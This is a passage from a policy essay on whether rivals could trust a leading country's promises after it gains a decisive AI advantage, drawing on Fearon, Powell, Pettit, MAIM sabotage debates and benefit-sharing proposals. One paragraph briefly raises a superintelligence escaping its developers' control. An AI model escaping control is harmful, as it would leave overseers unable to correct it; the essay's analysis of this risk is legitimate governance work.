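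Some leaders frighten their rivals on purpose. Admiral Fisher threatened the German fleet to deter Germany from war. In the early 1980s, American ships and aircraft probed the Soviet border, partly to unsettle Soviet commanders, while Reagan believed it was clear that his country was peaceful. Soviet officers may therefore have understood the probes better than Reagan understood their effect. Amodei's stick is also a threat. Even if a threat is meant defensively, the person making it has no reason to be surprised when the rival feels threatened.

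A rival may also really be aggressive. Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) distinguishes greedy states, which the usual advice is to deter with military strength and resolve, from insecure states, which the same measures may frighten further. Jervis criticized scholars who blamed the Cold War on a spiral of misperception for assuming, while offering little evidence, that the Soviet Union basically accepted the existing order and acted out of fear. These scholars and the advocates of stronger deterrence disagreed mainly about what Moscow wanted.

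Even a leader who knows about these biases may reasonably choose suspicion. Suppose an unnecessary arms race would do a country 10 units of harm, and wrongly trusting an aggressive rival would do 100. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is aggressive, suspicion has an expected harm of 7, from the 70 per cent chance of a needless arms race, and trust has an expected harm of 30. Suspicion does less expected harm unless the chance of aggression is below about 9 per cent. Jervis made this argument without numbers, and it applies to both sides. A Chinese leader who thought America was probably benevolent could still treat it as dangerous, because wrongly trusting it would be much worse than wrongly suspecting it.

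## Can a promise of good treatment be believed once nobody could enforce it?

Even a rival that made none of these mistakes and knew that the leading country meant well might be right to reject that country's promise. James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why governments ever fight, since war is costly and both sides would gain by agreeing in advance to whatever settlement the war would produce. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which two sides cannot reach a settlement they both prefer to war because one of them would later have reason to break it.

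Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a man who has been killed cannot punish his killer later.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

The gunslingers wish each other harm, but preventive war in Fearon's account requires neither ill will nor secrets. A rising country and a declining one bargain repeatedly over a dispute, and each fully understands the other's aims. Once the rising country is stronger, it will ask for more, because the other will then concede more to avoid a war it would probably lose. The declining country therefore attacks early if it expects to lose a lot of power and a war now would not do it too much damage. It does so to avoid the terms it would have to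 accept later, even if it never expects an invasion.

Fearon thinks this problem played some part in the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. Both governments had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

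In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out the most that a rising country can credibly promise. It can hand over everything it has today, but in later periods it will never settle for less than it could get by fighting, so it can credibly offer only what is left. A country with a decisive advantage could take nearly everything with little loss, which leaves almost nothing to offer. A larger promise may be sincere, but to believe it, the rival would have to trust the leading country's character.

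When both governments care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for war is that *Δ* × (1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. Here *d* is the share of the stakes that war would destroy, and *Δ* is the rise in the leading country's chance of winning from one round of bargaining to the next. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, *Δ* has to exceed 0.25, so a rival facing an even fight today would attack if it expected the other side's chance of winning to jump above 75 per cent. A decisive advantage would push that chance close to 100 per cent, and the rival would then hold back only if war destroyed more than about a third of the stakes.

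Speed matters as much as size. If the same 50-point rise came in ten steps of 5 points, the leading country could make a new concession at each step to keep the rival from attacking. An intelligence explosion might not leave time for those concessions. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem significantly increases the risk of war before either side develops it.

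### A worked example

Powell's model assumes the stronger country is certain to press its advantage. Suppose instead that it might keep its word. Everything the two countries care about is worth 1 in total, spread evenly over ten periods, and the leading country has a new government in each period. It promises the rival half, or 0.05 per period. The rival could instead act now, while it still can, and expects that to be worth 0.25 after subtracting its losses.

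If each government keeps the promise with probability *p*, and nobody restores it once it is broken, the rival receives its share in the third period only if three governments in a row have kept their word. The promise is therefore worth

*V* = 0.05 × (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*¹⁰) = 0.05 × *p*(1 − *p*¹⁰) / (1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.9, *V* is about 0.29 and the rival accepts. If *p* is 0.8, *V* is about 0.18 and the rival does better by acting now. The break-even point is about 0.87. A government that keeps its word four times out of five is fairly reliable by the standards of international politics, but the chance that ten such governments in a row keep their word is 11 per cent.

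A more generous offer helps up to a point. With *p* at 0.8, the leading country would have to promise about 70 per cent of the stakes instead of half. If *p* is below about 0.72, the rival should refuse even a promise of everything. A larger promise is also presumably more tempting to break. Longer promises are harder to believe, and lock-in requires one that lasts indefinitely. If the same stakes were spread over 40 governments instead of ten, the promise would be worth only 0.11 with *p* at 0.9, and the break-even value of *p* would rise to about 0.96.

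The answer also depends heavily on what the rival could gain by acting now. If war would be so destructive that acting is worth only 0.05, the break-even point falls to about 0.5. A nuclear-armed rival might then accept a promise that it thought each new government had an even chance of breaking. The leading country would be wrong to take this as trust, because the rival would be accepting out of fear of war.

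The model assumes a value for *p* without explaining it, whereas Powell's argument suggests that *p* would fall as the lead grew. It treats each government's decision as independent, although a promise that five governments have kept may be harder for the sixth to break. It assumes that the rival gets nothing if the promise is broken, although a government might only cut the rival's share by a third. The model also ignores discounting. A ruler who cared mostly about the next few years would value the promise more, since the early governments are the most likely to still be keeping it. And it treats the rival as one person, so it cannot represent a population that would welcome terms its rulers would refuse.

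### Can anyone know another government's intentions?

The rival might doubt that the present government means what it says. Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks the rival could never settle that doubt. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. His International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, gives the reasons. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Knowing a state's goals wouldn't be enough either, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. Behaviour can mislead because peaceful states have a motive to look tough and aggressive ones to look peaceful.

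In a later book, Rosato argues that great powers mistrusted each other even in cases that others cite as examples of trust, including the British-American rapprochement and the end of the Cold War. He concludes that fierce competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China's rise continues.

Four scholars replied to him in the same journal, in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Correspondence*. Kydd had already argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that states can reassure each other with costly signals, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leading country is trustworthy, and the leading country then takes a risky conciliatory step. If a trustworthy country would take that step eight times out of ten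 and an untrustworthy one only twice, the rival should raise its estimate to 80 per cent.

This is a good answer to Rosato, who shows mainly that a rival can never be certain, because the rival in the worked example doesn't need certainty. If the only doubt were about the present government's sincerity, and a sincere government could bind all its successors, the promise would be worth 0.5 times the chance of sincerity. The rival should accept once it thinks that chance is better than even.

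The intentions of a country on its way to dominance are unusually hard to judge. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to behave well while others can still stop it. If an untrustworthy country would take a given conciliatory step seven times out of ten, a rival that sees the step should raise its estimate that the country is trustworthy only from 50 to 53 per cent. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. American observers could learn little from its cooperation with American-led institutions, because a China that meant to overturn those institutions later would have cooperated too. Chinese observers can now make the same argument about an American company's offer to share the benefits of AI.

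Yoder adds that even honest states often avoid the most convincing signals because those leave them exposed. Selling China advanced chips would be strong evidence that Washington did not intend to hold it back permanently. Amodei opposes such sales because they would shrink the lead his plan depends on.

Public commitments are easier to make, but they add more credibility to threats than to assurances. A president who backs down from a threat of force may look weak to voters, while one who breaks a promise to an unpopular adversary may lose nothing. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking such promises, or not at all. Allies might object, but those that depend on the leading country for their security have little means of punishing it.

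Better information might not reassure Beijing. Powell notes that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Shortly before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not "see any way of accommodating him". Amodei's aims are nothing like Hitler's, but a party leader who fully believed Amodei would learn that he wants intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within.

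### Will the next government keep the promise?

In the worked example, each successive government could break the promise, so the rival needs 87 per cent confidence in every one of them. If the promise bound them all, 50 per cent confidence would be enough. Doubts about successors therefore damage the promise's credibility more than doubts about sincerity, and a rival can hold such doubts without finding anything wrong with the people who made the promise.

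In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Boris Yeltsin, who signed for Russia, may well have meant it. Twenty years later, his successor seized Crimea. Ukraine had given up less than it seems, because Moscow had kept operational control of the weapons. Still, Ukraine's leaders could reasonably wish they had asked for more than a promise.

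Democracies can go back on their word faster, because they replace their leaders more often. In 2015 the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the agreement, withdrew from it in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. American voters were entitled to elect a president who opposed the agreement, and a foreign government deciding whether to give up its own AI would have to consider that they could do so again.

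Iran could still respond to the American withdrawal, and in 2019 it began to exceed the limits. A country that had surrendered its means of catching up could not respond this way, so the new president would have even less reason to hesitate.

### Would kindness be enough?

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to a government having arbitrary power over others even if it were certain to be kind. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination, and holds that one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it uses that power. His standard case is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats the slave or gives him an unpleasant order, but the slave's good life lasts only as long as the master allows it, so he has to watch the master's moods, flatter him, and avoid saying anything that might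 annoy him.

A rival living under a benevolent AI hegemon would be in a similar position. It might have excellent medicine and fast economic growth, but its officials would have to think about Washington's mood before they voted at the United Nations or arrested a dissident with American friends. The worked example leaves out this loss of independence. With *p* at 0.9, the promise is worth only 0.04 more than acting now, so a rival that valued its independence at more than 0.04 would refuse. If it valued its independence at more than 0.25, it would refuse even if it knew that every government would keep the promise.

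Pettit's argument makes sense of complaints that Americans have found perverse. Putin's objection at Munich to a world with one master did not depend on the master being cruel. He may have wanted to be a master himself, but Pettit's argument doesn't require the person complaining to be admirable.

Other philosophers reject the idea. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a master who is certain never to interfere takes away very little freedom. Thomas Simpson argues that Pettit's ideal is impossible, because a large enough group of citizens could always combine to oppress any individual. Simpson's objection is strong against Pettit's account of life inside a state, but it matters less here. Citizens would have to organise first, and others might stop them, whereas a government with a decisive advantage could act alone whenever it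 liked.

Carter and Kramer's point is harder to dismiss, because Canada has lived for generations beside a country that could conquer it, and few people would call Canadians slaves. Pettit could reply that the United States would lose its alliances and face opposition at home if it conquered Canada, so its power over Canada is far from unchecked. How much domination troubles a country seems to depend on how much the stronger side would lose by misbehaving, and a side with a decisive advantage would lose very little.

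Pettit's theory is awkward for Beijing too, because people who cannot vote their rulers out are already dominated. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), he proposes that countries with representative governments should avoid dominating one another and should help other peoples gain such governments where this is possible and productive. Amodei could accept the second aim, but the first is harder for him, because a coalition led by Washington would leave South Korea or France about as dependent on American goodwill as China would be. The coalition's democratic members have the strongest claim not to be dominated, under Pettit's theory, of all the states the plan would leave behind.

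### What defenders can reply

Defenders of a democratic lead can point to courts and legislatures, which can obstruct a president who wants to abuse foreigners, and to journalists and opposition politicians, who can expose him. Their best evidence is how the United States treated the enemies it had completely defeated. It ended the occupation of Japan in 1952, and with Britain and France it ended that of West Germany in 1955. Both countries became rich democracies that argued with Washington over trade. A promise to Japan in 1945 would have been as unenforceable as any promise about AI, but on the whole the Americans behaved well.

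They also wanted both countries as allies against the Soviet Union, so this was not a pure test of kindness, and they kept Okinawa until 1972. Rosato denies that democratic institutions restrain leaders much. He argues that presidents can use their authority and access to secret information to get the policy they want, and that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. That seems too sweeping, since a government with critics at home at least has to justify itself. But foreigners cannot vote in American elections, and Yoder's evidence suggests voters do little to protect promises made to an adversary. Democratic restraint probably makes *p* higher than it would be for a dictatorship, but not high enough for a rival to stake its survival on.

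The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a closer precedent for a decisive AI advantage. The United States did not use the bomb to dictate terms to Moscow, even though some Americans urged it to. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman had the city supplied by air. That July he told David Lilienthal, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Lilienthal recorded the remark in his diary, and it wasn't meant for the Soviets to hear, so it is good evidence that Truman's reluctance was real.

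A Soviet official might have answered that Truman had used two atomic bombs in 1945 on a country that had none. During its monopoly, the United States also had too few bombs for them to be decisive, so restraint was prudent as well as decent. And because the Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, it never found out how the United States would have treated it if it had remained without one.

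China had no nuclear weapons until 1964. Its leaders decided to build them in January 1955. That March, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. He never used them, but hearing him contradict Truman so soon would have given China's leaders no reason to reconsider. American conduct in these years supports the claim that a democracy can hold a terrible advantage without abusing it, but gives much less support to the claim that a rival could have counted on this.

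The last defence is that the alternatives are worse, so the rival doesn't need to trust anyone. Kagan argued in 1998 that the world would like American power less if another country held it, and Amodei fears permanent rule by an AI-equipped autocracy. If the alternatives are that bad, a rival might be better off with an unreliable friend. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has since relied on treaties and the goodwill of stronger countries. It has had a more peaceful history than most of its neighbours.

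Abundance strengthens this defence. Suppose powerful AI raised the value of the stakes from 1 to 5, while acting now was still worth 0.25. The promised half would then be worth 0.25 in each period, and the rival should accept if each government had only about an even chance of keeping the promise. This is probably the best argument for the entente's offer, and it is strongest for a poor country with no prospect of building such systems itself.

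It is much weaker for China. If acting now would preserve China's chance of developing the same technology, the value of acting grows along with the stakes. If both grow fivefold, the break-even point returns to about 0.87.

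## What would a rival that does not believe the promise do?

A rival that does not believe the promise has to act while it can still affect the outcome. It can speed up its own AI work, copy the leader's, withhold materials the leader needs, sabotage the leader's projects, threaten or start a war, or bargain. If it doubts the lead will ever become decisive, it can also wait. Its choice depends mostly on how far behind it is and how much warning it expects.

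### Racing harder

A rival that thinks it can win, or at least stay close, has reason to develop AI faster. One way to do that is to spend less time on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much competing teams would cut safety to gain speed.

In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

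If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. Teams settle where these effects balance, at *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* at 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25 per cent for two fully hostile teams, 70 per cent for five, and zero for two teams with half the enmity.

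The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's or their own capabilities. If each of two fully hostile teams learns only its own capability, a weak team compensates by taking more risks, and the chance of disaster rises from 25 to 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the more capable team always wins but takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the chance of disaster is about 52 per cent.

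A team that knows it is far ahead has room to be careful, which supports Amodei's argument for a buffer. But he also hopes for an "eternal 1991", and a Chinese official who takes that to mean the end of party rule could put *e* close to 1. The model also leaves out much of what governments can do, since its teams can respond to one another only by changing how careful they are.

### Copying and withholding

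Stealing the leader's model makes sense for a rival that cannot catch up through its own research but has enough chips to run the copy. A trained model is largely files of numbers, called weights, so anyone who obtains the files has the system. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney wrote that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A reader who defended deterrence counted such theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap. But the rival would have to keep stealing, since a copied model falls behind as soon as the leader improves its own.

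Withholding materials suits a rival that supplies something the leader cannot quickly replace. The rival can start with a small restriction and lift it later, and a restriction is much less likely than an attack to start a war. But each restriction encourages the customer to look for other suppliers, as the members of Pax Silica are doing, so the rival loses leverage over time. Delaying the leader helps only if the rival uses the time to catch up.

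### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that powerful states would respond to any rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Sabotage might begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

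The leader's good intentions would not prevent this. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. Even a country that believed the assurances would have reason to fear that the leader might lose control of its AI. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by Hendrycks and co-authors, asks Americans to imagine Beijing on the verge of an insurmountable lead, and suggests that a reasonable United States might then consider threatening sabotage.

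Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence because a government that expects rivals to wreck its project has less reason to start it. This is deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that it will fail. Deterrence by punishment convinces an opponent that retaliation would outweigh the gains from success. Hendrycks and Khoja report that three RAND analysts objected to threatening another country's AI work as "unilateral and coercive". The two reply that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. A leader who sincerely meant to share the benefits would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack and might retaliate.

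### Would it deter anyone?

A threat works best if the leader knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects this to be visible to rivals and to take months to produce a superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis answers that others expect the process to be much faster, so rivals might have no time to react. Automation also increases gradually, which lets a leader advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and even its developers can't predict by how much.

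Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a foreign government might not notice that a laboratory had automated its research, whereas a power grid failure would be obvious.

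Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies would also have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that work on the most advanced models, some at several sites. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence and attack, or they might miss a real breakthrough. A government that expects its rival to attack by mistake has a reason to strike first.

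Inspections would help, and advocates of MAIM hope that threats will persuade states to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a rival needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Satellites partly solve this problem, since they can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Openness might also be dangerous, because teams in the racing model take more risks when they know one another's progress. Armstrong and colleagues don't simply recommend secrecy, though, because they acknowledge that it can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

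The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several ways. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and retaliation would almost certainly be devastating. None of this is clearly true of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation and is closer to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the objection but makes MAIM less reassuring, because nuclear deterrence gives both sides a reason not to strike first, while MAIM depends on the weaker side being willing to do so.

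Sabotage might also only slow the leader down. A developer can continue from a saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have, according to MIRI. In the role-playing exercises about an AI race that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly.

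The more the leader stands to gain, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it. If the leader gains *G* from success and loses *C* if its project is wrecked, it will go ahead unless the chance of being stopped is above *G*/(*G* + *C*). If *G* is ten times *C*, that threshold is 91 per cent. Governments dislike risking huge losses, so a lower chance might be enough in practice. If the leader protected its projects against everything short of missiles, rivals could threaten it only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable.

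### War

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would start a preventive war. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. They think a rival could become more willing to attack if the leading state's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

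The rival might also hope to keep the war small by attacking only data centres or chip factories. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in one war game about an AI race, players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. But the rival cannot be sure that the other side will keep the war small. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

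Hendrycks and Khoja think that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, which could describe Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its models. In mid-2025, Paul Triolo warned in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that if China's leaders thought American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made in Taiwan, they might move against the island when they otherwise would not.

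### The Manhattan Trap and the case for bargaining

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify the race also make it self-defeating. They are that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. But a rival government that believed this would have strong reason to steal the leader's work or attack the leader. The leader would lose its lead if it left its project open to theft, but sealing the project off would give rivals a reason to attack.

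They see three ways for a leader to escape this dilemma and find none convincing. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, but a project that size would be visible in its energy use, supply chains and staff. Or rivals might think they could still win, in which case the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

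Winning the race would also be dangerous. An AI strong enough to overpower the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed for such a lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman assume that AI could give a decisive advantage but do not defend that assumption, so their argument would do little to persuade someone who expects slow progress, though that person also has less reason to race.

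If the argument is right, both countries would prefer mutual restraint to racing, a situation Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. As in Graylin's stag hunt, a little trust is enough, since holding back is better for a country that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same.

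RAND has described a study in which the race could instead be a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice even against a rival that holds back. That would follow if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good it would be to win. People who are confident that their country would win safely and rule kindly will value winning highly, so belief in one's own benevolence makes the race harder to avoid. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could make cooperation possible.

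Bargaining makes sense while the rival still has something the leader wants or fears, and the rival should start early because its leverage shrinks as the lead grows. Wildeford and Delaney describe a settlement in which Washington accepts limits on its own AI to avoid war with China, and an alternative in which Washington hides its progress, strengthens its defences and threatens massive retaliation. An American president might find the alternative easier to defend at home, because a settlement reached under threat could look like giving in to blackmail.

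### Waiting

Waiting is reasonable for a rival that expects the leader's advantage to be modest or temporary. A rival might expect this if it agrees with Fearon, and with Wildeford and Delaney, that its nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Kreps and colleagues also raise the possibility that AGI would mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

A rival government can prepare while it waits. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, blame much of the danger on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient so that the country has less to fear from conflict. A rival could make its own networks and armed forces more resilient too. But the advantage could arrive suddenly, and a government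 that waited because it thought superintelligence was science fiction might not recognise the warning signs.

### What China has done

China has mostly built up its own capacity and kept its other options open. Rendall and colleagues do not think it is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Triolo reported in The Cairo Review that Huawei was trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and he took DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 as evidence that American controls had not stopped Chinese progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued that people exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities and that it might become a closer competitor with unlimited computing power. Beijing's later limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips suggest that it would accept slower progress for independence.

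China has also withheld materials. It banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States in 2024. In April 2025, during a trade war over tariffs, it restricted rare earths, and The Cairo Review mentions production stoppages at electric car makers. Beijing announced much broader controls that October, then suspended them for a year after Xi met Trump in South Korea. It evidently used them to bargain over trade and chips, not to respond to any particular bid for superintelligence.

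Chinese companies have released many of their models openly, which, as AI Frontiers notes, makes their progress easier to follow, though a laboratory could publish one model and keep a better one private. China has also made proposals for global governance and introduced a network of AI safety organisations at the Paris summit in February 2025. None of this looks like how a government would act if it expected a rival to dominate it within a few years.

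The evidence of copying is weaker. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and in 2026 Anthropic asked the US government to act against distillation and chip smuggling. Both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, although the Founder Park writer also assumed that Chinese developers learn from American models. Distillation does not require stealing a model's weights, and the accusations do not show that the Chinese government directed it.

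No confirmed case of Chinese sabotage against an American AI project appears to be public, though a successful covert operation might look like an ordinary technical fault. In April 2025 MIRI asked why governments had not gone beyond export controls to stop one another's AI progress. The sanctions Beijing was reportedly considering in 2026 would have been similarly mild.

China's leaders may doubt that AI will be decisive, or they may fear American retaliation. They may also think their laboratories are close enough to catch up, in which case they have little reason to attack. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would remove that reason for restraint.

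## Could a plan be designed that rivals would accept?

China's leaders have some reason for restraint while they can still hope their laboratories will catch up. A plan that ended that hope would have to give them something else to rely on, such as a veto over the leading country's actions, a way to verify those actions, or something they would keep if that country changed its mind. The Baruch Plan of 1946 gave Moscow no veto over punishment for violations and very little to rely on until the Americans decided it was time to disarm. Several proposals for AI are meant to offer rivals more.

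### An AI that serves everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a superintelligence guided by what people would want if they knew more. It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict, and it would count everyone alive equally, including its programmers. One of his stated aims was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's first instructions, since an AI built this way in Beijing should behave like one built in California. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a design would bring the enmity between teams close to zero, and teams that don't mind losing take full precautions.

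A plan that gave every person's wishes equal weight would, on paper, favour China, which has about 17 per cent of the world's people, against 4 per cent for the United States. But it would be unattractive to rulers anywhere, because a president's wishes would count for one part in eight billion.

But a rival could not check any of it. Nobody knows how to calculate such wishes, and engineers would have to decide what "knowing more" means before the AI could begin. A Communist Party official would probably expect American engineers to conclude that a well-informed Chinese citizen is a liberal. The fight over values would then move to the choice of engineers. Yudkowsky considered a last judge, a person who could look at the predicted result and cancel it but not change it. A rival might ask for a judge of its own, but that judge would see only the preview the leader's machine produced.

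Yudkowsky later treated the idea as too difficult for the first powerful systems. Somebody would therefore hold the power in the meantime, the period a rival has most reason to fear.

### Sharing the gains

A promise to share money is easier to check than a claim to have good values. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by the AI governance lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise now to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Signing costs a company little today, because it will probably never earn that much.

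Suppose a clause required a company to pay 1 per cent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in profit would owe $209 billion, about $25 for each person alive. A company that made $20 trillion would owe $6.8 trillion, or about $830 each.

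A rival could audit the accounts and keep any payments it had already received, but it could not veto what the company built. The clause also binds only the company, whose government could forbid the payments. An equal split of that $209 billion would send about $35 billion to China, which Congress seems very unlikely to allow.

The clause assumes that promises are easy to make before anyone knows who will win. That reasoning could apply to governments too, but it fails once one of them thinks it knows who will win. After meeting Xi in November, Trump told Fox News that America was "leading in AI by a lot" (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*).

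*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to keep outsiders from undercutting either commitment. This would bind the leading countries to safety rules as well as everyone else. But China would have no vote on what counts as safe and would still face the chip controls.

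### What the leader cannot take back

Anyone designing a plan to share AI has to decide how much of the benefit the leader can withdraw. If the leader can withdraw everything, as with a model that runs in its own data centres, a rival has little reason to rely on the offer. If it cannot, the rival is safer, but the leader also cannot cut off people who misuse the model. A hospital can keep using a downloaded model to read scans, but a security ministry can also keep using it to find dissidents, and so can anyone who strips out its safeguards to get help with a pathogen.

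In the earlier worked example, a promise of half the stakes was worth only about 0.18 to the rival if each government kept it with probability 0.8, against 0.25 for acting at once. Now suppose the leader hands over a share *a* at the start, for good, and promises the remaining 0.5 − *a* as before. The offer is worth

*a* + 0.357 × (0.5 − *a*),

which passes 0.25 once *a* is above about 0.11. Delivering a little over a fifth of the promised share early, and beyond recall, would be enough to turn a refusal into an acceptance.

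Vaccine recipes and designs for cheaper batteries are well suited to early delivery, because the recipient can keep them and they are hard to use against the giver. Even a vaccine helps a repressive government, which can claim the credit and tax a healthier population, but withholding it would leave that population worse off. Chips and model weights are less suitable because, although they are worth more to a rival, they are much more dangerous.

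The calculation also assumes that the leader can't take back what it gave. But a leader with a decisive advantage could destroy the chips it had supplied, or the factories making the batteries. Early delivery therefore protects a rival only if the leader's advantage never becomes decisive, or if the rival keeps some means of resisting.

### Owning part of the project

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving AI development with companies and letting people and governments across the world buy shares in them. A Brazilian pension fund that owned shares in an American company would gain if AGI made the company more valuable, so Brazilians would have less reason to want it to fail. The scheme needs no new world body, because company law and stock exchanges already exist. Shareholders would get audited accounts and a vote, though usually a small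 one.

Their shares would be only as safe as the host government allowed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. They had a strong case, but any government that might one day quarrel with Washington has to consider the precedent. Washington also screens Chinese investment in sensitive companies and could refuse it. Defenders can answer that seizing foreigners' shares would frighten allied investors, who would probably own far more of them. The risk of frightening those investors would give Japan some protection, but China much less.

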